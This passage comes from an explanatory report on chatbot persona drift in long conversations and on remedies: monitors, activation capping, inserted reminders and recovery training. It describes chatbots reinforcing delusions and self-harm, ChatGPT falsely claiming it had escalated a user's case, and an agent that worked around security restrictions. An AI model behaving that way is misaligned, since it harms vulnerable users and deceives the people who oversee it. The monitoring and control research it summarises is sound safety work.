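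The weakness that Microsoft had described in 2023 was still present in 2025. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", although it is more exact to say that the training's influence on the replies degrades.

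OpenAI chose to improve the model's behaviour in long conversations instead of forbidding them. In October 2025 it built a test from long conversations selected because models were likely to fail in them. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable on this test. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that, in long conversations where the danger became clear only gradually, safe responses had risen by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company didn't give the rates before and after, so it is unclear how many failures remain.

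In outside tests, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, which was released after the October 2025 improvements, still discouraged self-harm less often when they gave it more of the earlier conversation. This suggests that the problem outlasted those improvements. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the tests used different conversations and standards.

### Reminders to take a break

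ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with a question about whether this is a good time for a break and a button labelled "Keep chatting". In July 2026 Anthropic added break reminders and quiet hours to Claude, but users have to set them up.

Two American states require reminders from companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

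Roose's conversation with Bing lasted about two hours, so neither three-hour reminder would have appeared.

A reminder is mainly meant to help the user, and it may do so, but it doesn't affect the persona. A pop-up in the app isn't part of the context, so the model reads the same text it would have read without it. If the user returns to the same chat in the morning, the whole history is still there, and a character that was declaring its love at midnight can continue from that point. A break resets the persona only if the user opens a new chat, and neither law requires the reminder to suggest this.

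The reminder might have some effect if the chatbot wrote it in its own turn, because a plain statement that it is an AI system would add an example of the assistant persona to the history. But one example would have little effect after fifty replies in another character's voice.

### When the model ends the conversation

Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat. Its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that matters morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had tended to end harmful conversations when it could. Anthropic told the models to end a chat only as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive user, or when a user asked them to. It told them not to do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A turn limit has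 no such exception, so it can cut off a person in crisis mid-conversation.

Claude's threshold for ending a conversation seems to have been high. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending the chat, but it kept responding. Anthropic removed both models with the feature from the Claude apps in January 2026. It did not announce the feature for any later model in its release notes up to November 2026, so it is unclear how many current models have it.

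Letting the model end the chat is a flawed remedy for unaligned personas, because the decision falls to the same model whose character has changed, and it reads the same history. A chatbot that has taken on the role of a devoted lover has little reason, in character, to leave. A hostile one might end the chat when the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic also designed the feature for conversations where the user behaves badly, but in the *Avatar* dispute the user was polite throughout.

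Ending a chat doesn't always clear its context. The user can immediately start a new chat, which clears the context, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allowed editing so that people wouldn't lose important long conversations. If Claude ends a chat at turn 40 and the user rewrites the message from turn 39, the first 38 turns stay in the context.

### Memory across chats

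A new chat is a fresh start only if nothing carries over from the old one. Bing's web searches had already weakened this protection in 2023, when a search in a new conversation retrieved von Hagen's tweet.

Memory features now deliberately carry text from one conversation to another. Anthropic offered memory to subscribers in October 2025 and to free users in March 2026. Since July, Claude has kept its memory as separate entries, which it reads and updates during conversations. Since August, the same memory has covered both ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks. Users can edit or delete the entries, and the memory excludes subjects such as health and beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

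Suppose a user has spent weeks treating a chatbot as a conscious being with a secret name. A memory entry that records the name and the relationship would start each new chat closer to that character. The old replies would be gone, so the effect should be weaker than that of the full history. Still, Jain and colleagues found that summaries of people's earlier conversations made some models more sycophantic. Nobody seems to have run the same test with a hostile persona.

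Turning memory off would restore the clean reset, but a model without memory can't connect a seemingly innocent question to the suicidal intent a user expressed in a previous chat. In May 2026 OpenAI described its approach to this problem, called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats for a limited time. On tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries and related training raised GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and those mistakes would also carry over into later chats.

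### Agents that run for weeks

Resetting the context is even harder with long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that can work for hours, days or even weeks without human involvement. Such a task has no natural point at which to clear the context, and an agent that lost its history halfway through might repeat work or undo it.

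Clearing the context also leaves the agent's work in place. An agent that wrote notes, plans or code while in the wrong character will read them when it starts again. The leftover shares in Menon and colleagues' trading simulations are a similar case.

During internal use, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which fits the wearing-away explanation. After one of these models worked around security restrictions, OpenAI paused access to it. The company responded by training the model to remember instructions for longer and adding a monitor that follows the whole run, rather than by shortening the runs. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

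## Detecting an entrenched persona during a conversation

Turn limits interrupt every long conversation, including the many that are going well. A developer who wants to step in only when a persona is changing has to monitor conversations as they happen. The simplest monitor scores each reply separately and flags any score above a set threshold, but it can miss a persona that builds up gradually.

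### Why one reply at a time isn't enough

Suppose a monitor rates the hostility of each reply from 0 to 100. The developer sets the alarm at 70 because harmless replies sometimes score in the 60s, such as when a user asks for a villain's speech. The table shows two invented conversations.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing hostility: score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
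| Growing hostility: average of last three | – | – | 23 | 38 | 52 | 60 |
| One villain's speech: score | 10 | 10 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One villain's speech: average of last three | – | – | 28 | 28 | 28 | 10 |

No reply in either conversation reaches 70, so the running average can't either. It needs a lower alarm level, say 50. The average crosses 50 at turn 5 of the increasingly hostile conversation and stays well below it in the conversation with the villain's speech. Lowering the alarm level for single replies to 50 would catch the hostility one turn earlier but would also flag the speech. The average can use a lower level because random scoring errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging three scores cuts the typical error by about 42%.

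A running average measures how strong a persona is, not whether it is growing, so a chatbot that scored 55 on every turn would also set off the alarm. To detect growth, the developer could compare the average for turns 4 to 6 (60) with the average for turns 1 to 3 (23). The check on single replies is still necessary, because Bing Chat almost certainly threatened Marvin von Hagen in its first reply, before there could be any trend.

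Scores can also rise because the user is asking for harsher things. A developer could rule this out by periodically asking the same question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, though each check requires an extra reply. Resistance to correction, the other sign of entrenchment, won't appear in the scores until someone tries to correct the model.

Real chat logs give some support for looking back over many turns. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to the 19 people in the study of delusional spirals, using that study's labels to see what predicted an undesirable reply. A larger share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation multiplied the odds by 4.7, and an undesirable user message immediately before the reply multiplied them by 2.7. The length of the conversation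 made no clear difference.

These figures don't rank the influences exactly, because a share, a yes-or-no label and a length have different units. A high share of earlier bad content may also only reflect that a conversation was delusional throughout. That would make the share weaker evidence of a cause, but a monitor could still use it for prediction. A single bad reply predicted little, since the correlation between one reply's label and the next was only 0.09.

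### Reading the model's activations

A company that runs the model can monitor its activations as well as its words. As the model writes each reply, the monitor averages the activations over the reply's tokens and projects the average onto the Assistant Axis, which gives one number per reply. If that number falls from turn to turn, the model is moving away from the assistant persona. In the conversation where Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to die, Lu and colleagues found that the model had drifted away from the assistant persona beforehand, so an alarm based on this number might have given some warning.

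Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time, and calculated the rate of harmful answers. The position of the first reply correlated with this rate at 0.39 to 0.52.

Squaring these correlations shows that position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Each rate was also an average over 440 questions, and averages are easier to predict than single replies. So a developer couldn't use the axis to say with any confidence that the next reply would be harmful.

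The axis is better at ruling harm out than at predicting it. Models whose first reply was at the assistant end very rarely gave a harmful answer afterwards, although Qwen's help with the fake passport shows that harm is still possible there. Models far from that end sometimes gave harmful answers, but distance alone didn't determine how often. The *demon*, for example, gave more of them than the *angel* at about the same distance. In Qwen, the traits most opposed to the assistant's include *enigmatic*, *subversive* and *dramatic*, which a harmless persona could also have.

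Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for specific traits such as hostility or deceit, could help distinguish a harmful persona, such as a demon, from a benign one, such as an angel. A developer can build them the same way Bigelow and colleagues built their steering directions. The monitor then projects the activations from each new reply onto several of these vectors and tracks each trait separately. Lu and colleagues built vectors for 240 traits, but they used them to map the models' characters rather than to raise alarms.

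Choosing specific directions is important because most of the variation in activations has little to do with character. In 18,777 chatbot replies, the main persona directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation. Lu and colleagues think that much of the rest reflects the content and grammar of the reply, so an unusual subject would often set off an alarm for any unusual activations. With persona vectors, the developer has to choose the traits in advance and may miss ones that matter. For example, a character like HAL 9000, who stays calm and polite while trying to kill people, would score low on hostility.

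### Reading the text

Monitors that read the conversation's text work with any model, even one whose activations the developer can't see. The best-known example comes from the case of Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks later gave his transcripts, more than a million words, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

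The tools were classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed them to study users' emotional well-being and released them publicly in March 2025. Adler applied some of them to a sample of 200 messages from the Brooks conversations. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, these were the rates for two of the categories:

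| Category | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| "Unwavering agreement" with the user | More than 85% |
| "Affirm the user's uniqueness" | More than 90% |

OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step and hadn't committed to using them in practice.

With rates this high, even a crude alarm would probably have gone off. But chatbots often agree with people, so a developer also needs to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations. Suppose the agreement classifier flags 30% of ordinary replies, and the alarm requires at least 15 flags in 20 replies. If the flags are independent, 20 ordinary replies would set it off about once in 23,000 times, while 20 replies at Brooks's rate of 85% would set it off 93% of the time. Real flags come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common than this, but a classifier that is too unreliable to judge a single reply can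 still be useful when its flags are counted over 20.

Adler ran the classifiers after the conversations had ended, and the overall rates don't show how early they would have flagged a problem. If ChatGPT agreed with nearly everything from the first day, a monitor could have caught the problem quickly, but it would have been detecting a constant tendency to agree rather than one that grew over time.

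ChatGPT was no use as a monitor. When Brooks realised what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review. A few hours later it said that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team, but their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, so an alarm would have helped him only if it had led to a better response.

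A second language model can also read the whole dialogue and judge it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this method on signs that a user was forming a one-sided emotional attachment. The monitor judged each dialogue five times independently and combined the results under three alarm thresholds, from tolerant to conservative. It could detect the attachment from the user's messages or the chatbot's, sometimes as early as the first message. However, Claude had written all 30 test dialogues, and invented examples are often clearer than real conversations.

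For real conversations, developers could adapt the 28 categories of message that Moore and colleagues defined for analyzing chat logs, which include chatbots claiming sentience and users expressing suicidal thoughts. Tracking these categories separately would show how a chatbot's behavior is changing, which matters because a chatbot that increasingly agrees with the user needs a different correction from one that has started to declare its love.

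### Forecasting a switch

The methods so far measure a change that has already begun. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported on a formula for predicting one. Johnson and Huo had just published it in the journal *Patterns*, and the news agency put its record at 18 correct predictions out of 19. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, had set out the formula in February:

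n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

- n* is the number of desirable pieces of text the model will write before it switches to undesirable ones. The user of the formula rounds it up, and counts a negative result from the top line as 0.
- Pᵢ is a vector for each part of the conversation so far, which comes from the activations in the model's second-to-last layer.
- B is the average vector for six desirable example phrases, such as "The Earth is round".
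- D is the average vector for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat".
- T is a constant that depends on the model's design.
- The dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives a larger number when the vectors have more in common.

The top line adds up how much more the conversation resembles the desirable phrases than the undesirable ones, giving more weight to the parts that should attract more attention. If this total is negative, the model switches to undesirable text immediately. The bottom line measures how far each new piece of desirable text pushes the model towards undesirable text. If this value is negative, desirable text reinforces itself and the model can keep producing it indefinitely.

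Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with vectors of two numbers: B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral passage A = (0.4, −0.3). Suppose T is 1 and a conversation consists of A, two added passages, and A again. If both added passages are (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives 0.14, so the switch comes after one piece of desirable text. If they are (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.3, so the switch comes after four pieces. In principle, a developer could delay a switch by adding suitable text.

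In the February test, Johnson and Huo asked six small models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They used the formula to predict whether undesirable text would come immediately or later, and it was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. By May they had added a larger model, Pythia-12B, and the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. Europa Press reported 18 out of 19, which leaves out two borderline cases.

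The test falls far short of showing that the formula can predict when a chatbot will start behaving badly. All seven models had only been through pre-training, so they had no assistant persona to lose. The undesirable category also included off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this old often write without any change of character. A warning is most useful when the switch doesn't happen immediately, but the February test had only five such cases.

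The measure of success wasn't fully independent of the formula either. Johnson and Huo counted a switch when the activations matched D at least as well as B, which is nearly the same comparison as in the formula. They also checked the results by having Claude and human readers classify 704 sentences. The two methods agreed in 16 of 18 cases on whether undesirable text appeared, and both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". The choice of example phrases adds more uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each set, the direction of the prediction was uncertain for many combinations of model and question.

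Europa Press also reported that tests of leading commercial chatbots showed the patterns the formula predicts, but the match was only qualitative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to high-risk prompts, with rates that varied by subject. Johnson and Huo argued that features like these were consistent with the formula, but they had no access to ChatGPT's activations and couldn't calculate n*. Their analysis of the 207,443 replies used labels on messages, so it didn't test the formula's vectors either.

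Johnson told the agency that the order of a conversation matters as much as its content. When he and Huo asked the same questions in two orders, one order produced only undesirable answers and the other only acceptable ones. But the simplified formula is a sum of vectors, so the order of the questions can affect the result only by changing the vectors or the replies that the model adds to the conversation. The formula also hasn't been tested on the task that matters most here, forecasting when a post-trained chatbot will turn hostile or deceptive in a live conversation.

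### Comparing the methods

| | Axis and persona vectors | Reading the text | The forecasting formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to activations | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Cost of each check | A few simple calculations | Another program or model has to read the text | A few simple calculations |
| Preparation | New vectors for each model | Categories to define and check | Example phrases for each subject, and new vectors for each model |
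| Privacy | Can keep just a few numbers per reply | Has to read what people wrote | Can run on the user's own device |
| False alarms in fiction | Likely on the axis, fewer with well-chosen traits | Fewer if the monitor can see that the user asked for fiction | Not tested |
| False alarms in therapy-like talk | Likely on the axis | Possible, since warmth and agreement are often appropriate | Not tested |
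| Evidence so far | Assigned roles and simulated users | Synthetic dialogues and real transcripts | Small models' answers to short questions |

A developer who rents a model from another company usually receives only its text, so the first and third methods are mainly for companies that run their own models. Reading the text can also become expensive. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every turn will have read a total of 5,050 turns by turn 100, and making five independent judgements each time would multiply that by five. Checking only every tenth turn reduces the total from 5,050 to 550 but delays the alarm. A company that can use both the axis and a text monitor could measure the model's position on the axis at every reply and send a conversation to the monitor only when that position stays low for several turns.

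With this combination, the text monitor would also read less private conversation, though the reduction would be uneven. Models drift furthest from the assistant in emotional conversations, so the monitor would often read the most messages from people who had confided something painful. Even a stored list of axis positions could reveal that a conversation was probably personal. Johnson and Huo designed their formula for models that run offline on phones, where a warning wouldn't require sending anything to a company.

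False alarms matter because unaligned personas are probably rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 develops one, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. Ending the conversation at every alarm would mostly cut off novelists and people in distress. Such a monitor is only practical if the first response to an alarm is mild, such as a closer check.

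None of these studies tested a persona monitor during people's live conversations with a chatbot. The closest public test of a live alarm involved a system meant to detect danger to the user. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with alerts to parents when a child might be in serious danger. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One wrote that she needed to make a plan "to end it". Even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, the parents' accounts received no alert. It is unclear from the test whether the system missed the danger or detected it but had too high a threshold for alerting a parent.

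## Restoring the assistant persona without ending the conversation

Since most alarms are likely to be false, any correction has to cause very little disruption for a novelist or a grieving user. Developers can change the model's activations, add text to its context or retrain it.

### A floor on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. While the model reads and writes, software checks its position on the Assistant Axis and raises it whenever it falls below a set floor:

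h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

- h is the model's activation vector for one token at one layer.
- v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length 1.
- ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, which gives the position on the axis.
- τ (tau) is the floor.
- min picks the smaller of two numbers, so it gives a negative number below the floor and 0 everywhere else.
- The arrow means that the result replaces h.

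If the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3 along v, which raises the position to 5 without changing the rest of the activation vector. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the rule changes nothing.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor using the positions of 912,000 replies from the models, some as their ordinary selves and most in assigned roles. Of the floors they tried, at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the 25th best balanced preventing harm with preserving ability. It was also close to the ordinary assistant's average position. Many normal replies must fall a little below that average, so the cap probably adjusts even a well-behaved model quite often.

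Capping a single layer had too little effect to be useful. The best results came from capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in both cases somewhat past the middle of the model.

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an assigned character likely to answer it. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. The models did no worse on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the cap works.

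A 60% cut would also leave the rate of harmful responses far above the 4.5% or less seen without an assigned character. The original rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would fall to between 26% and 35%.

### Replaying the conversations that went wrong

The replayed conversations are more relevant to entrenchment. Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages again with the cap on throughout. In the conversation about awakening an AI, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusion. It discussed AI consciousness with suitable caution and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Llama recognised the other user's suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

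In a third conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Without the cap, Qwen encouraged their plan to go off-grid. When they said they would never talk to anyone else again, it promised, "I will be with you forever". With the cap, it still offered emotional support but gently suggested contact with other people.

The simulated users' messages in all three conversations were fixed in advance, so they kept encouraging the persona even after the model's replies became calmer. That makes the replays a fairly demanding test in one way, but it also means the users couldn't change tactics. A real user who noticed that the chatbot had become more guarded might argue with it or ask for the old character back.

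The replays also tested only whether the cap could prevent a persona from developing. The cap was on from the first turn, so the model never wrote the replies that would otherwise have filled its history. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether switching the cap on after a persona had developed for 20 turns would restore the assistant persona.

In theory, a cap should cope with a long history better than a steady push towards the assistant, because it pushes harder the further the model has moved. In the invented example for Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the log odds of the persona were 0 after 16 examples and 6 after 64. Keeping its probability at 5% (log odds of −3) would take a push of −3 after 16 examples and −9 after 64, so enough examples would eventually overcome a push of fixed strength. But a cap only helps if the persona moves the model along the axis being measured, and a persona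 that lies calmly and politely might not move it below the floor.

### Who can use a cap, and what it costs

Capping, like monitoring the axis, is an option only for companies that run their own models. Lu and colleagues tested it only on Qwen and Llama and describe its use in real products as an open problem.

The cap could also make role-play worse. None of the four benchmarks measured fiction or character work, where users want the model to move away from its assistant persona. The insider-trading conversation is mildly reassuring, because Qwen still accepted the role of the broker while refusing the user's unethical requests or suggesting legal alternatives.

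A more selective version might suit a writing app better. Lu and colleagues note that replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling. A developer could then put a ceiling on a persona vector for hostility without suppressing a pirate character's accent. They didn't try this, and it would depend on the developer choosing the right traits in advance.

### One short exchange

A developer without access to activations can add text to the conversation instead. After finding that long coding sessions changed many models' manner, *ContextEcho* inserted two user messages with scripted replies, about 78 tokens in total, between the session and the test question. The first message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about its relationship with the user. The second asked for a one-line computer command with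 no explanation and gave an example.

For nearly all the models, this brought the ratings close to 3, the score for a fully assistant-like answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0.83 to 3.00, though it had scored only 1.47 after meaningless filler, so the exchange did more than undo the drift. Claude Opus 4.1 hadn't drifted, scoring 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session, and the exchange still raised it to 2.77. The exchange seems to have imposed a stricter manner than these models normally have. The reminder also gave away the answers to some of the test questions, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences is unlikely to name the kind of code it finds most beautiful.

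To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers ran placebo versions on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5. The placebos had the same four-message structure but contained nothing about the model's identity.

| Text inserted | Average rating (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Exchange about converting units | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
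| The real exchange | 2.91 |
| Its instructions alone, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement. Apparently, any brief, businesslike exchange makes the next answer more businesslike, which is what we would expect if the latest-message explanation is right. The rest of the improvement came from the content of the reminder, and just repeating the instruction worked at least as well as the full exchange.

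The content of the inserted exchange hardly affected how often the model kept to a required format. On four formats that the exchange didn't demonstrate, Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the real exchange and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo.

The position of the reminder mattered too. When the researchers put the same statement about identity in the system prompt, four Claude models scored between 0.15 and 0.43 points lower than with the exchange. The researchers suggest that a recent exchange influences models more than a distant system prompt does. Li and colleagues' success with repeating the system prompt fits this explanation.

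The effect on tone lasted surprisingly well. Sonnet 5's ratings stayed near the top of the scale after about 100 more messages from the coding session, even though similar messages had originally changed its tone. But nobody in those messages disputed the reminder. A user in love with a chatbot would probably dispute it at once, and for the effect to last, a 78-token exchange would then have to outweigh weeks of affectionate replies.

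### Reminders in Claude

Anthropic has used a reminder of this kind in its own product. According to a leaked copy on Mintlify, a documentation site, the company told Claude to give honest feedback instead of automatic praise and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mental illness. It also told Claude to maintain "a clear awareness of when it is engaged in roleplay", an instruction aimed at persona drift.

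Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a post on a blog for people with AI companions, says the software silently adds this text to the end of a user's message once the conversation passes a certain length, or when a classifier flags something. The blog isn't an authoritative source on Anthropic's software, but the placement would make sense, because the newest message has the strongest immediate effect on the reply.

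The placement also has the drawback that Claude has to obey some text in the user's turn and distrust other text there. According to the same leaked instructions, users can add text to their own messages and attribute it to Anthropic, and Claude should treat such text with caution if it encourages bad behaviour.

Many users disliked the reminders. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* criticizes the safety system for being visible to users and for treating long conversations as a problem in themselves. Users told the magazine that their long conversations with Claude eventually turned into discussions of the reminders. The article is a polemic and gives no figures, but this side effect is plausible, because a model may respond to a warning about mental health instead of the user's question if the warning comes last.

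In 2026 users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. Noqta (2026) reports that it did so at 8:30 in the morning and after short coding sessions. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in later models. Noqta attributes the habit to wellbeing instructions in the system prompt and the long-conversation reminder. An expert told Fortune (2026) that Claude might instead be wrapping up because its context was nearly full, and that only further research by Anthropic could determine the cause. If Noqta is right, a reminder meant to prevent one unwanted persona helped create another, much less harmful one.

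### Changing instructions partway through

Anthropic has since given developers a way to add a reminder without putting it in the user's message. Its *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how to insert a new system message between turns. In the example, a code-review assistant receives a new rule after giving its first review.

Another possible remedy is to remove the bad replies from the history, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiment. But rewriting the history has become harder with some new models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that a request can fail if a developer changes an earlier message or the system prompt and then sends back the model's private reasoning. Anthropic recommends putting changed instructions in the newest turn or adding a system message.

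The same guide explains how to "keep caution from piling up" in agents that ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Any reminder that the software repeats can cause a similar buildup. With twenty warnings about possible delusions in the conversation history, a model may start to treat an ordinary user as a patient.

### Training a model to recover

Developers can also train a model to behave well after a history of bad replies, a skill that Sydney may have lacked. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to teach it to Llama 3.1 8B with about 4,000 training examples. Some examples were full of insults or harmful answers but ended with a polite reply or a refusal. Others were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary skills.

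They combined this training with input cleaning, which strips out the special markers that would make invented replies look like the model's own turns. They then tested the model with up to 48 bad examples in the context and had two other models judge its answers. The table gives the share of appropriate answers, averaged over the two judges.

| Test set | Neither defence | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
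|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests, first set | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |

Cleaning alone failed most of the time on the insults, which come closest to a hostile persona. It would not help in a conversation like the *Avatar* dispute, where Bing Chat had written the hostile replies itself. Training is more promising, because half of the bad histories in the training data used the standard markers and so looked to the model like its own words.

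After training, adding examples no longer made the bad answer more likely on three of the four sets. On the fourth, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that about 256 examples would bring the harmful behaviour back, roughly four times as much text as fits in the model's context window. This extrapolation goes well beyond their data, but it suggests that training reduced the effect of each example.

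This kind of training could damage in-context learning, since it teaches the model to ignore a pattern in its context. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the trained model strings of ones and zeros with the matching "odds" and "evens", but no instructions. It learned the rule as well as it had before the training. It also refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a general conversation test barely changed, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10.

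The main drawback of the training appeared in long, friendly conversations. The judges found the trained model's replies appropriate but preferred the original model's, by 53% to about 20% on a set of real chats. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Training against one persona had slightly changed the assistant's own manner, though the researchers expect a larger and more varied set of normal conversations to reduce this effect.

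Another attempted fix, steering the model's activations to help it tell its own words from the user's, either did nothing or also disrupted normal conversation. The steering used different directions from the Assistant Axis, so this result doesn't contradict the results on capping, but it shows that changing activations isn't automatically safe.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the examples in its context were unrelated questions with bad answers. A conversation where each reply builds on the last could be harder to recover from.

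### Results for the models of 2026

Companies now test their models over several turns before release and publish summaries in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6, but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. That could help against gradual escalation, because the model would question the user's goal before revealing much.

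In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8, although the new model's answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

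These comparisons show whether a new model is better than an old one, but not whether either model gets worse as a conversation grows. Two models can be equally good on average and both be less reliable at turn 50 than at turn 5. To measure any decline, a company would have to make the same request early and late in a conversation.

Aigazine describes a chart published by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer safe replies as conversations became longer, while the October version stayed near 100%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on OpenAI's own test, and the outside tests of the later GPT-5.4 were less encouraging.

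The Claude results also suggest that system prompts keep some of their influence over several turns. In both single-turn and multi-turn tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's app than without a system prompt. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the system prompt in its app. Developers who use these models without that prompt wouldn't get the benefit.

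### If the user wants the character back

The three explanations of entrenchment predict different results for these remedies. The last column shows whether researchers have tried each remedy while a user kept encouraging the persona.

| Remedy | If context accumulates as evidence | If the system prompt wears away | If the latest message decides | Tested against a persistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
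| Activation capping | Should hold in a long history, if the axis captures the persona | Should hold, since it doesn't depend on the prompt | Should moderate each reply | Yes, in a few replayed conversations |
| One inserted exchange | Adds a little evidence for the assistant, which later replies can outweigh | Renews the instruction for a while | Should work until the user pushes again | No, only with coding and filler text |
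| Regular reminders | Add some evidence for the assistant each time | Keep renewing the instruction | Should work if they come with the newest message | In everyday use, but not in a controlled test |
| Recovery training | Should make each bad reply count for less | Shouldn't stop the prompt from fading | Should help little with a new provocation | No, the questions were unrelated |

Capping has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from a few conversations with simulated users. The other remedies are still untested in the important case, where a persona has developed over many turns and the user tries to bring it back after the remedy. Researchers could let a persona develop over 30 turns, apply one remedy at turn 31, and have a simulated user spend the next 20 turns trying to revive the persona. They should also continue some copies of the conversation without the remedy, to tell whether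 the remedy worked or the persona would have faded anyway.

The simulated user should also be free to respond to what the model now writes and to try new tactics, as the people who revived Sydney did.
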